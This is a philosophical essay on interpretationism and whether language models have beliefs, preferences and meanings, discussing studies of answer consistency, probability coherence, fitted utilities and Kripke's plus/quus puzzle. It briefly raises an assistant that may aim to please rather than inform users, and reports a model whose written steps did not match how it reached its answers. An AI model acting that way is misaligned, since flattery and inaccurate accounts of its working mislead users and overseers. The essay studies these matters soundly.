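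Interpretationists can also accept that some believers are very simple. Lederman and Mahowald note that on many views, rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs and desires, yet few people fear "superintelligent sardines". Such an undemanding notion of belief makes it easier to accept that models have beliefs, but it also makes that conclusion less informative. A user who learns that her assistant has beliefs in this sense still does not know whether it believes what it just told her about Canberra, or whether it would tell her the same thing tomorrow.

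## How consistent models' answers and choices are

Interpreting behaviour requires a pattern in it. Suppose an assistant names either Canberra or Sydney as the capital of Australia, depending only on how the user words the question. Neither belief would explain its answers. Whether models have beliefs therefore depends partly on how consistent they are, which researchers can measure from answers and choices alone.

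### The same question in different words

The simplest test is to ask the same question in different words. A user might ask "What is the capital of Australia?" in one conversation and "Which city is Australia's capital?" in another. An assistant that has a belief about this should name the same city both times. The rewording has to keep the meaning. Asking where the government sits would work for Australia but not for the Netherlands, because its capital is Amsterdam and its government sits in The Hague.

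In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, the newest from 2025. They used a language model to reword questions from four benchmarks, and automatic checks to remove rewordings that were too close to the original or had changed its meaning. They also switched off random sampling, so that any difference between a model's answers came from the wording.

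GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 percent of 1,129 short factual questions correctly in their original wording, and 38.4 percent when the researchers took its most common result across all the wordings of each question. Its grade changed with the wording on 29.7 percent of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. On 152 competition mathematics problems, its grade varied for only 7.7 percent. The smallest Qwen model's grade varied on almost 48 percent of 989 school mathematics problems. Larger Qwen models were more consistent, and reasoning at length before answering also reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

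These percentages compare grades, so they are not rates of contradiction. Answers to factual questions were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model asked for Australia's capital says "Canberra" once and "I'm not sure" once, it counts as inconsistent, although it has not contradicted itself. If it says "Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once, it counts as consistent, because both answers are incorrect. Some of the variation may also come from faulty rewordings, since human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on only 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs. Even so, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found similar inconsistency with multiple-choice questions, where a change of answer is easier to identify. Each question appeared in six wordings, and only a minority of models nearly always picked the same option.

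Faghih and colleagues noticed that models often answer correctly in at least one wording, and they infer that the knowledge is there but that the model does not reliably retrieve it. This inference needs more support than a single correct answer can give. A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing right, independently, on each of six wordings would get at least one right with probability

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

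In another test, models had to reword a question before answering it. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 percent while its wrong answers barely changed, which suggests that it had some knowledge it was failing to use. With GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent but wrong ones rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, so rewording mostly made it guess more often.

When a model's answer to an obscure question changes with the wording, an interpreter can say that the model has no belief on the matter and produces a plausible answer, as a person might when a quizmaster insists on one. This is simpler than crediting the model with two contradictory beliefs, which the interpreter has no reason to do.

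### Whether stated probabilities fit together

Many beliefs are a matter of degree, and degrees of belief can also conflict. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.7 to rain in Canberra tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain, though the two should add up to 1. If the model bet accordingly, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not. It would spend $1.20 in total and get back exactly one dollar, losing 20 cents whether or not it rained.

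*Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that models break this rule, as well as the rule that two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone. Its own test of frontier models concerns the law of total probability. If the weather depends on whether a cold front arrives, then

P(rain) = P(rain if front) × P(front) + P(rain if no front) × P(no front)

If a model gives the front a probability of 0.5, and rain a probability of 0.8 with the front and 0.2 without it, then its probability for rain should be 0.5. The test is whether the model's direct answer matches the probability calculated this way when it has to infer the hidden factor from evidence in the prompt.

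Inconsistencies in a model's probabilities are more serious when they are larger. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured models' probabilities for single claims and for claims conditional on others, then checked whether each pair could belong to one coherent set. At most 0.21 percent of the pairs were exactly coherent. But an exact test doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. A model that assigns 0.51 to rain and 0.50 to no rain fails it, and so does a model that assigns 0.9 to both. For the median model, the adjustment needed to reach the nearest coherent set was 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medical treatments and 6.2 for the definitions of words.

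A model could still have beliefs despite errors of that size. An interpreter can say that a model thinks rain is a little more likely than not without choosing between 0.55 and 0.6, and we rarely describe each other's beliefs more exactly than that.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if no single set of probabilities fits a model's reports, the model's beliefs may be incoherent, or the method of getting the reports may not convey those beliefs faithfully. An interpretationist can make this distinction without supposing that beliefs are hidden inside the network. If a model reports the chance of rain as 0.7 at one time and 0.5 at another, but always plans picnics as though rain were slightly more likely than not, its plans are better evidence of its belief than its reports are. If its plans vary as much as its reports, there may be no fact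 about how likely it thinks rain is. Perfect coherence would not settle the matter either, as the example of the woman with the umbrella showed.

### Fitting a scale of values to choices

Preferences should form a ranking, so if a model finds joke A funnier than joke B, and B funnier than C, it should find A funnier than C. Three comparisons with two possible results each give eight patterns, and two of these are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). Choosing at random in each comparison would therefore produce a cycle 25 percent of the time.

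*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge long answers to the same question and counted how often their preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This happened in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5, all lower than random choice would produce. Cycles can also result from the order in which the answers are shown. If the pairs appear as A and B, then B and C, then C and A, a model that always picks the first option will produce a cycle every time. Careful studies therefore show each pair in both orders.

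The largest claims about model preferences come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. A model had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers sampled each comparison repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome, which is a number for how much the model values it. Their statistical model, which they took from Thurstone, treats each utility as varying from one occasion to the next around an average μ with a spread σ:

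P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities matter only if they predict choices left out of the fit. Their predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by a broad multiple-choice exam, and preference cycles fell below 1 percent in the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. They conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Interpretationists should take this conclusion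 seriously, because they look for patterns like this one, in which a few hundred numbers predict thousands of choices.

### Whether the choices reveal values

According to the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs, using a four-point scale on which it had to favour one side and a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It again ranked the countries unequally on the four-point scale, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale.

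This does not show that the forced ranking was random. A person may sincerely say that two brands of tea are equally good and still pick the same one whenever she has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright, and they took the forced choices to reveal values that the denial leaves out. An interpreter has to account for both sets of replies. GPT-4o may value the lives unequally and conceal it, or it may value them equally but have a habit that breaks ties.

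A ratio of ten to one may seem too large for a tie-breaking habit, but the way the researchers derived it matters. For each country they fitted a curve of the form

utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

in which a reflects how much the number of lives matters and b how much the country does. Suppose that two countries have the same a. Then ten lives in one equal a single life in the other when their values of b differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. If the model pays little attention to numbers, so that a is only 0.1, a difference of 0.23 is enough. With spreads of 1, a model with these utilities would choose the favoured country only about 56 percent of the time when the numbers were equal. So an alarming exchange rate can come from a strong preference between countries, or from a very weak one in a model that barely responds to how many people are saved. The raw choices would show which of these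 was true of GPT-4o.

Khan and colleagues also tested five leading models of the time on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options or had the model reply with a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries surveyed, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, models compared cover letters written in different cultural styles. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

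The comparison with countries shows that reversing the list of answers in such a survey could change where it places a model among human cultures. It doesn't show that models are less stable than people, because differences between countries don't measure how much one person's answers change when the list is reversed. Survey researchers have long known that the design of a scale affects people's answers too, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge.

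### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether noise around a single ranking could explain models' inconsistent choices. They had seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

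If a chooser has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every item, its choices should follow a rule. For example, if it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. In almost every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than chance would allow, and significant violations remained with the wording and order held constant.

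This result does not directly refute the statistical model in *Utility Engineering*, which lets the noise differ from one outcome to another. A chooser with firm views of A and B but a vague view of C can break the rule and still have a single ranking. But no single ranking can explain majority choices that form a cycle, which Chawla and colleagues also found. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

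They suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent. If it uses the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of two thirds. This is the paradox of voting, in which consistent voters produce inconsistent majorities. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the runaway-car task, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while GPT-OSS 20B needed the equivalent of nearly four.

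The researchers fitted the same mixture to many people's answers to these dilemmas and got about 2.6 rankings for the whole group. A model that needs four rankings is therefore more like a group whose members disagree than like one undecided person, which is also how Chawla and colleagues describe it. They attribute the disagreement to the millions of people who wrote the training text and the many who rated answers in post-training.

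But differences in values cannot be the whole explanation, because it took nearly five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's judgements about city populations. Those rankings are more likely to be different ways of guessing. The estimate is less certain than the smaller ones, since the method was less accurate in simulations with five rankings.

For an interpretationist, the mixture again raises the question of whether to interpret the model as a whole or each conversation separately. A model with four rankings might be hard to interpret as having a single set of preferences, while the subject in each conversation might have consistent ones. A researcher could test this by asking for all three comparisons in one conversation and checking whether the first two predict the third. A correct prediction would not be conclusive, because the model could be adjusting its last answer to fit the earlier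 ones in its context.

### Stated preferences and what models do

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A stated preference is a general principle the model endorses, and a revealed preference is a pattern in its decisions about detailed cases. The two often differ in people as well, partly because people say what sounds good.

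How closely a model's stated values match its choices depends on the answers researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then decide what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured agreement between the two resulting rankings of values on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both parts, agreement was about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" while comparing values, agreement rose to about 0.7. Apparently the forced answers had mixed its firm preferences with many very weak ones.

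When the researchers also allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave a neutral answer nearly every time, leaving too few decisions to rank their values. An interpreter who still ranks such a model's 16 values from first to last adds an order that is not in its behaviour. The neutral answers are not a sign of inconsistency, and "it depends" is often the right response to a moral dilemma.

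A model's decision can also change when the context only makes the stakes explicit. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas with and without a note naming the values on each side. Larger models usually made the same decision in both versions more often than smaller ones, and most models did so more often after alignment training.

Deciding a hypothetical dilemma is close to stating a preference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their work. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. These utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fit, so the consistency found in *Utility Engineering* was not limited to older models.

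The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries, one from each version, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is consistent with chance.

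The models could have done better work, since entries written when the prompt urged them to make an effort beat entries written without the urging 76.8 percent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 percent. Consequences also had some effect. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries written for no stated cause.

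Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference will motivate a model elsewhere. This matters to interpretationists who follow Stalnaker in tying desires to action, because a ranking that guides only answers about itself is a poor candidate for a desire. But most of the outcomes in their study were lives saved in different countries, religions or animal species. Someone who would rather save one group than another might still write just as good an essay when the prize would save the second group. They also report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while effects on performance were mixed or absent.

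In this experiment, the desire to do what the prompt asks best predicts behaviour. It explains why urging works and fits Goldstein and Lederman's account of what models want.

### What past choices leave open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far more observations could remove these uncertainties under generous assumptions. They assumed that the AI always picks the option it expects to do best, that the observer knows which results the AI is trying to achieve, and that the AI's beliefs about the effects of its options are correct in the conditions observed so far. The observer doesn't know the AI's world model, meaning its picture of what causes what.

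In the simplest example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. The hospital then plans to give every patient a second drug that makes blood pressure good. The table shows which treatment works now, and which would work with the second drug according to two possible world models.

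| Patient type | Blood pressure now | Works now | With second drug, model 1 | With second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | B | B | B |
| 2 | poor | B | neither | A |
| 3 | poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | B | A |

At present A works for two out of five types and B for three, so the AI chooses B whichever world model it has, and everything the observer has seen fits both models. With the second drug, model 1 predicts B will help 80 percent of patients and A 20 percent, so an AI with that model keeps choosing B. Model 2 predicts A will help 80 percent and B 40 percent, so an AI with that model switches to A.

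The observations do set some limits. Patients whose blood pressure is already good should respond as they do now, while the others could respond in any way at all. The success rate that the AI expects with the second drug must therefore lie between

share with good pressure who recover now

and

share with good pressure who recover now + share with poor pressure

This gives a range of 40 to 100 percent for B and 20 to 80 percent for A. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Suppose instead that 90 percent of patients already had good blood pressure, and that patients who had good blood pressure and recovered made up 80 percent of all patients on B and 30 percent of all patients on A. The ranges would then be 80 to 90 percent for B and 30 to 40 percent for A, so the AI would certainly choose B.

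An AI's past choices are a good guide to what it will choose under new conditions if those conditions were already common when it made those choices. Observing the AI in several environments further narrows the range of choices it might make. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change, and neither it nor the observer knows how, Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out no choice. A similar limit applies to fairness, since no record from one environment can show whether the AI believes that a patient would have done equally well had she belonged to a different group.

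None of this refutes interpretationism, because the theory appeals to dispositions. These include what the AI would choose if every patient took the second drug, and the two world models differ on that. The result shows that evidence of what a system has done may not be enough to establish its dispositions. Similarly, if the true answer in every test is also the one the user wants to hear, we cannot tell from the record whether an assistant wants to inform her or please her.

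### What an interpretationist can conclude

These failures do not show that models have no beliefs or desires. An interpreter could not apply Davidson's charity to a system that contradicted itself everywhere, but the measured incoherence was more limited. GPT-4.1's grades stayed the same across wordings for about 70 percent of the factual questions and over 90 percent of the competition mathematics problems, and many incoherent probabilities were off by only a few points.

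The standard also has to be one that people can meet, and few of these studies tested people in the same way as models. Khan and colleagues compared the two directly on whether a few cultural attitudes predict the rest. They sorted 65 countries into groups using some of six cultural dimensions and compared the result with the grouping from all six. The match was close to chance when they used few dimensions and good when they used nearly all of them, both for the countries' real survey results and for models answering on the countries' behalf. Anyone who denied that models have attitudes because their answers on one subject don't predict their answers on another would have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people.

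Some of the results are better described as indeterminate. If GPT-4o's answers express no preference between two countries' lives, but it tends to pick one when it must choose, "it values them equally" and "it very slightly prefers one" may fit its behaviour equally well. If so, an interpretationist would hold that no further fact settles which is true. The same applies to a probability that varies between 0.55 and 0.6 from one question to the next.

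Another possibility is that models have beliefs on some subjects but not on others. We already think this about people, who may be certain of their own address but have no idea when the Treaty of Utrecht was signed. It also fits the evidence that consistency varies with the subject. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the runaway-car dilemmas, but its choices about jokes required about three, so an interpreter could credit it with a settled view about whom to spare but not about jokes.

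Any system will look consistent if the interpreter sees its answers first and then counts only the questions on which they agree. The interpreter should name a subject in advance, such as the capitals of large countries, and then test the model with new wordings, related questions and practical requests. Suppose the interpreter ascribes to a model the belief that Canberra is Australia's capital because the model says so when asked. If the model also addresses a letter to the prime minister in Canberra and corrects a user's essay that puts the government in Sydney, the belief predicts behaviour that the interpreter didn't use to ascribe it.

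## What makes an output a mistake

According to claim B, the interpretation that settles what a model means and believes also settles what counts as a mistake for it. But an output can be a mistake by several standards. Suppose an assistant says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. By a semantic standard, the answer is a mistake if the sentence is false or its words are applied to the wrong things. By a rational standard, it is a mistake if it doesn't fit the assistant's other beliefs. By a role-based standard, it is a mistake if an assistant shouldn't have said it. The verdicts depend on why the assistant gave the answer.

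| What lies behind "Sydney" | Is it true? | Does it fit the assistant's beliefs? | Should an assistant say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes that Sydney is the capital | No | Yes | No |
| It believes that Canberra is the capital, and slips | No | No | No |
| It thinks "capital" means a country's best-known city | Not in English, though what it has in mind may be true | Yes | No |
| The user asked it to play someone who failed geography | No | No, but it is not stating a belief | Yes |
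| It has no beliefs and means nothing | Only if a reader supplies a meaning | The question does not arise | No, just as a calculator should not display a wrong digit |

The semantic standard has two parts. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, distinguishes using a word correctly from applying it correctly. Suppose someone thinks "cow" means horse, mistakes a cow for a horse, and calls it a "cow". She has applied the English word to the right animal, but only because her two errors cancel out.

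Almost all philosophers accept that a meaningful word applies correctly to some things and not to others. Some hold that meaning also creates obligations, so that anyone who means green by "green" ought not to call a tomato green. The first claim is weaker and easier to defend, since a novelist can have an ignorant character say something false without breaking any obligation. Berg's arguments require only this weaker claim, as does the best-known puzzle about where correctness comes from.

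### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke set out this puzzle in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that all the numbers a woman has ever added were below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Everything she has done so far fits quus as well as it fits addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which her answer can be correct. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and the sceptic accepts this. It is correct in the second sense only if her "plus" stands for addition, and the sceptic asks what makes it stand for addition.

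The sceptic grants that the speaker has a perfect memory and knows every fact about her past behaviour and her mind. She might remember learning a general instruction for adding, such as to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. If no fact about her rules out that meaning, no fact makes it true that she meant addition.

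Kripke held that any answer must identify a fact that makes the speaker's word stand for addition and not quus. It must also show why she is justified in saying 125, and predicting that she will say 125 does not show this.

### A model that adds only short numbers

Some language models behave as if they were computing a function like quus. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained several models to add and then tested them on longer numbers. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6 percent of sums in that range right, but only 13.6 percent with 31 or 32 digits and 2.3 percent with 33 or 34. We could say that it fails at adding long numbers, or that it succeeds at computing a function that agrees with addition up to about 30 digits and then departs from it.

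The simplest way to decide would be to look at the model's dispositions. Dispositionalism is the view that a speaker's dispositions to use a word fix what it means. Barman and colleagues always took the model's most probable output, so each sum has exactly one answer, and we can define a function

F(x, y) = whatever the model answers when asked for x + y

The model never makes a mistake when computing F. If all its dispositions count equally, including the ones we wanted to call errors, its "+" means F. More testing would only tell us more about F.

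The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives a human example of this problem. Smith never carries digits, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to call this a wrong answer to an addition problem, but his dispositions fit addition without carrying, a function he computes perfectly.

A person's dispositions are also finite, while addition applies to numbers of any size. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered that even a glass has dispositions we could never test, such as a disposition to break if someone struck it near a distant star. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same glass there, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to add very large numbers. What she would say with that brain tells us as little about her as the fact that she could beat the world chess champion with it. The same difficulty arises for a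 language model, because it can take in only a limited number of tokens.

### Errors as noise around a rule

An interpretationist can give some dispositions more weight than others. Suppose a model answers 1,000 sums and gets 12 wrong, with no pattern to the errors. One interpretation is that it means addition and occasionally slips. Another is that it means a function that matches all 1,000 answers, but this interpretation has to list the 12 exceptions one by one and gives no reason to expect any particular answer to the next sum. The first is simpler and will probably predict the model's next answer correctly about 99 percent of the time.

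Lewis gave a related answer to Kripke. He said that quus is a worse candidate than addition "by a disjunction", meaning that someone who follows it does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. On his view addition is more natural, and naturalness makes some properties better candidates for what a word means. Simplicity is therefore part of what makes an interpretation correct, rather than evidence about some hidden meaning.

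Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness applies both to physical properties and to mathematical functions. Another objection is that a speaker knows immediately that 125 fits what she means, without working out which function is most natural. Reiland argues in *Rule-Following II* (2024) that this kind of objection has less force against a theory of mental content than against a theory of language. Using a word is usually an intentional act that the word's meaning must guide, but a mind does not intentionally choose the contents of its most basic thoughts. Lewis's answer could therefore explain why a state represents addition, even if it doesn't explain how a speaker follows a rule.

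A preference for simple rules also gives the wrong result for Smith. "Add without carrying" is simple and predicts all his answers, while "add, but with errors" needs a further clause about carrying. To count his 28 as a mistake, the interpreter has to look beyond his written sums. If Smith counts two piles of 19 coins, gets 38 and then crosses out his 28, the best interpretation is that he was trying to add. If he insists that 28 was right and that counting coins is irrelevant to "+", he probably means something else by it.

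The same test applies to Lucie-7B, but its errors are harder to dismiss as noise, because nearly all its answers beyond 32 digits are wrong and a model that does little except write sums provides hardly any other behaviour to interpret. A general assistant can also explain what addition is, check its answer by subtracting, and accept a correction. If it does all this with long numbers but still gets most of the sums wrong, there is a strong case that it means addition.

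Linguists make a similar allowance when they distinguish a speaker's underlying ability (competence) from what she does on a particular occasion (performance). People have trouble with sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", in which one clause sits inside another. They do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that limited memory was the obstacle. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) finds no sign of this distinction in language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how they handle such sentences.

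That is too general a conclusion to draw from one kind of sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the format of a prompt or limits on the output can also hide what a model can do. One test of reasoning about other people's beliefs requires an answer in a fixed format. A base model may be unable to produce that format but still give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. An interpreter then has a reason to call the failure a slip of performance, because removing the format requirement reveals the correct pattern.

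Barman and colleagues removed one such obstacle for Qwen3-0.6B, which had been trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits. At 23 and 24 digits it got no sums right. After they retrained it with markers that helped it line up the digits in columns, it got 34.2 percent right. The markers gave no information about carrying, so misaligned digits were probably one cause of the earlier failures. But the retrained model has different weights and dispositions, so its success is weaker evidence about what the original model meant than a person's success with pencil and paper would be about what that person meant.

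### Warren's conditions

Calling an error "noise" requires a principled way to choose the dispositions that count. In 2020, the philosopher Jared Warren proposed one that does not mention meaning. As Berg and the Stanford Encyclopedia describe it, Jones means addition by "+" if his disposition to answer with the sum meets three conditions:

- It operates in normal situations, in which nothing interferes with his thinking.
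- It is general, so he gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of those situations.
- It is stable, so the share of other answers approaches zero as he makes more independent attempts.

Warren uses the conditions in which people's minds evolved and developed to say what counts as interference without mentioning correct answers. Mind-altering gas interferes with Jones's arithmetic. Oxygen also affects it but doesn't interfere, because human minds evolved with oxygen around.

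For a language model, the nearest equivalent of this history is its training. Sums with 31 digits would then fall outside Lucie-7B's normal situations, so its errors on them would not be evidence that it means something other than addition. Warren handles cases that are too big for a speaker by building complex dispositions out of simple ones. Someone who can add single digits and carry can add numbers of any length by repeating these steps. But this applies to a model only if it has the simple dispositions and adds by combining them.

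The stability condition also needs adjusting for a model that samples its answers at random. If an assistant says "Sydney" in one fresh conversation in a thousand, the share of wrong answers settles at 0.1 percent, not zero, however often we ask. Reiland describes the condition as getting the same result after checking and rechecking. On that reading, the assistant can meet the condition if its checks correct the wrong answer.

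Berg argues that the conditions don't exclude all variants of quus. Suppose Jones keeps adding 68 and 57, and consider a function that agrees with quus on attempts whose number is prime (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and with addition on all the others. If he always says 125, he is wrong according to this function only on the prime attempts. These make up 25 percent of the first 100 attempts but only about 7.8 percent of the first million. The share approaches zero, so Warren's condition allows this function as well as addition.

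Another example is a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms". She knows they are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. She is clear-headed and her answers are consistent, so on Warren's account her word "elm" means "elm or beech", and she is right every time she calls a beech an "elm". Berg thinks she is plainly making mistakes.

Warren concedes that some errors may occur even in normal situations. Berg thinks this concession is fatal, because if dispositions in normal situations determine what Jones means, an error there must be an error by some other standard, and Warren has not said where that standard comes from. Warren has tried to exclude errors, but Kripke asked what makes them errors.

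This part of Berg's criticism is hasty, because Warren can say that a rare wrong answer is wrong by the standard of the function Jones follows in the overwhelming majority of cases. But those cases fit more than one function, as the prime-number example shows. An interpretationist can exclude the strange function because addition is simpler, and can interpret "elm" using everything the speaker says about trees. Interpretationism therefore does better than Warren's theory on both examples, but only by adding a preference for simple and sensible interpretations that does not come from the speaker's dispositions.

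### Where the rational standard comes from

Some philosophers conclude from Kripke's puzzle that nobody can explain meaning in other terms. Williams concedes less. He explains meaning but takes facts about what is rational as given. This matters for claim B because, on any interpretationist theory that uses charity, the interpreter needs a standard of rationality before she can choose an interpretation. That standard helps determine the interpretation, so the interpretation can't determine it.

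Where people agree about what is rational, this makes no practical difference. Anyone will count it against a model if it says that Canberra is the capital and then that Australia's capital is on the coast. But people disagree about whether an argument's source should affect how we judge it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi 2026) discusses this case. GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of an argument about national security from 0 to 1. Its average rating was 0.359 when the prompt attributed the argument to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it attributed the same words to College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the attribution made almost no difference, and the ratings were 0.742 and 0.721.

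In an earlier set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4 defended both policies in different conversations. In one it wrote that an argument's strength should depend on its reasoning and evidence, whoever makes it. In another it wrote that it is important to consider the source.

An interpreter who thinks that an argument's source is irrelevant to its strength will see the gap in Sol's ratings as a mistake. Another interpreter might see it as a reasonable suspicion that CODEPINK did not write the text. Loi thinks that sources can matter when we can't check a claim ourselves, but that doubts about who wrote an argument should not affect a score for its strength. Loi therefore recommends explicit rules about when a model should take sources into account. If the model's own behaviour supports both policies, the interpreter cannot use charity to choose between them without bringing in a view of her own. A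 defender of claim B can avoid relativism by saying that there are facts about what is rational, but these facts would set the standard for every thinker, however its behaviour is best interpreted.

### A test of rules

Barman and colleagues take from Kripke the lesson that correct answers to a fixed set of questions do not show that a model has learned a rule. They therefore tried to test separately whether a model can form a rule and whether it can keep applying it. They used ten models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, all far smaller than current leading systems, and switched off the Qwen models' ability to reason at length before answering.

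In one experiment, a model read a story problem in which Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express her income as a formula, (a − b − c) × d. It then had to apply its own formula to another story with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes ceramic parts. The experiment used 214 such pairs of stories.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the new problems about equally well without a formula, at 91.6 and 90.2 percent. When they had to write a formula and apply it, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 percent. The researchers then made the numbers much larger, up to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas in each condition, but it got the right answer from 181 of them with the original numbers and only 90 with the larger ones.

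This fall is better evidence of trouble with arithmetic than of trouble with rules. Qwen3-32B scored 45.3 percent when given the same huge numbers with their labels but no formula, about the same as the 43.5 percent it scored with its formula. Most people couldn't multiply 13-digit numbers without paper, but we wouldn't conclude that those people don't know what multiplication is.

Another experiment gave models 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on one line, and the rule to apply to each. It checked their working as well as their answers. OLMo-2 32B answered 57.4 percent correctly, but gave both a correct answer and sound working for only 17.6 percent. Guessing would get about 50 percent right, so many of its correct answers were probably luck. For Llama-3.1 70B, the figures were 80.0 and 69.0 percent.

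The clearest results come from a third experiment, in which the models had to add two numbers by repeating a simple procedure and recording every step. At each step they had to add the last digit of each number and any carry, write down the resulting digit, and remove the digits they had used. The share of sums that Qwen3-32B got right fell from 90 percent with five-digit numbers to 39 percent with 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1 70B's share fell from 82 percent to zero.

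Even at five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums had a correct record. Asked for 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded zero as the result of every step, which would make the sum 100,000, but then gave the right answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, it almost always removed the right digits, but it got the carry right only about half the time, which is no better than always writing the same value.

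This result counts against explaining the model's long sums as Warren would, by combining simple dispositions. In this experiment, the model's correct answers did not come from the steps it wrote down. It may have added correctly in some other way, and keeping an exact record in a prescribed format is itself difficult. But an interpreter who sees only the sums would be wrong to infer that the model followed the procedure in the prompt.

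The tests usefully measure how reliably a model applies a rule, but they don't answer Kripke's challenge. A model that passed them all would still fit some function that differs from addition at 36 digits. Failing them wouldn't settle the matter either, since the model could mean addition and be bad at it. Barman and colleagues make the first point against other benchmarks, but it applies equally to theirs. They also have to assume that addition is the right rule for judging the answers.

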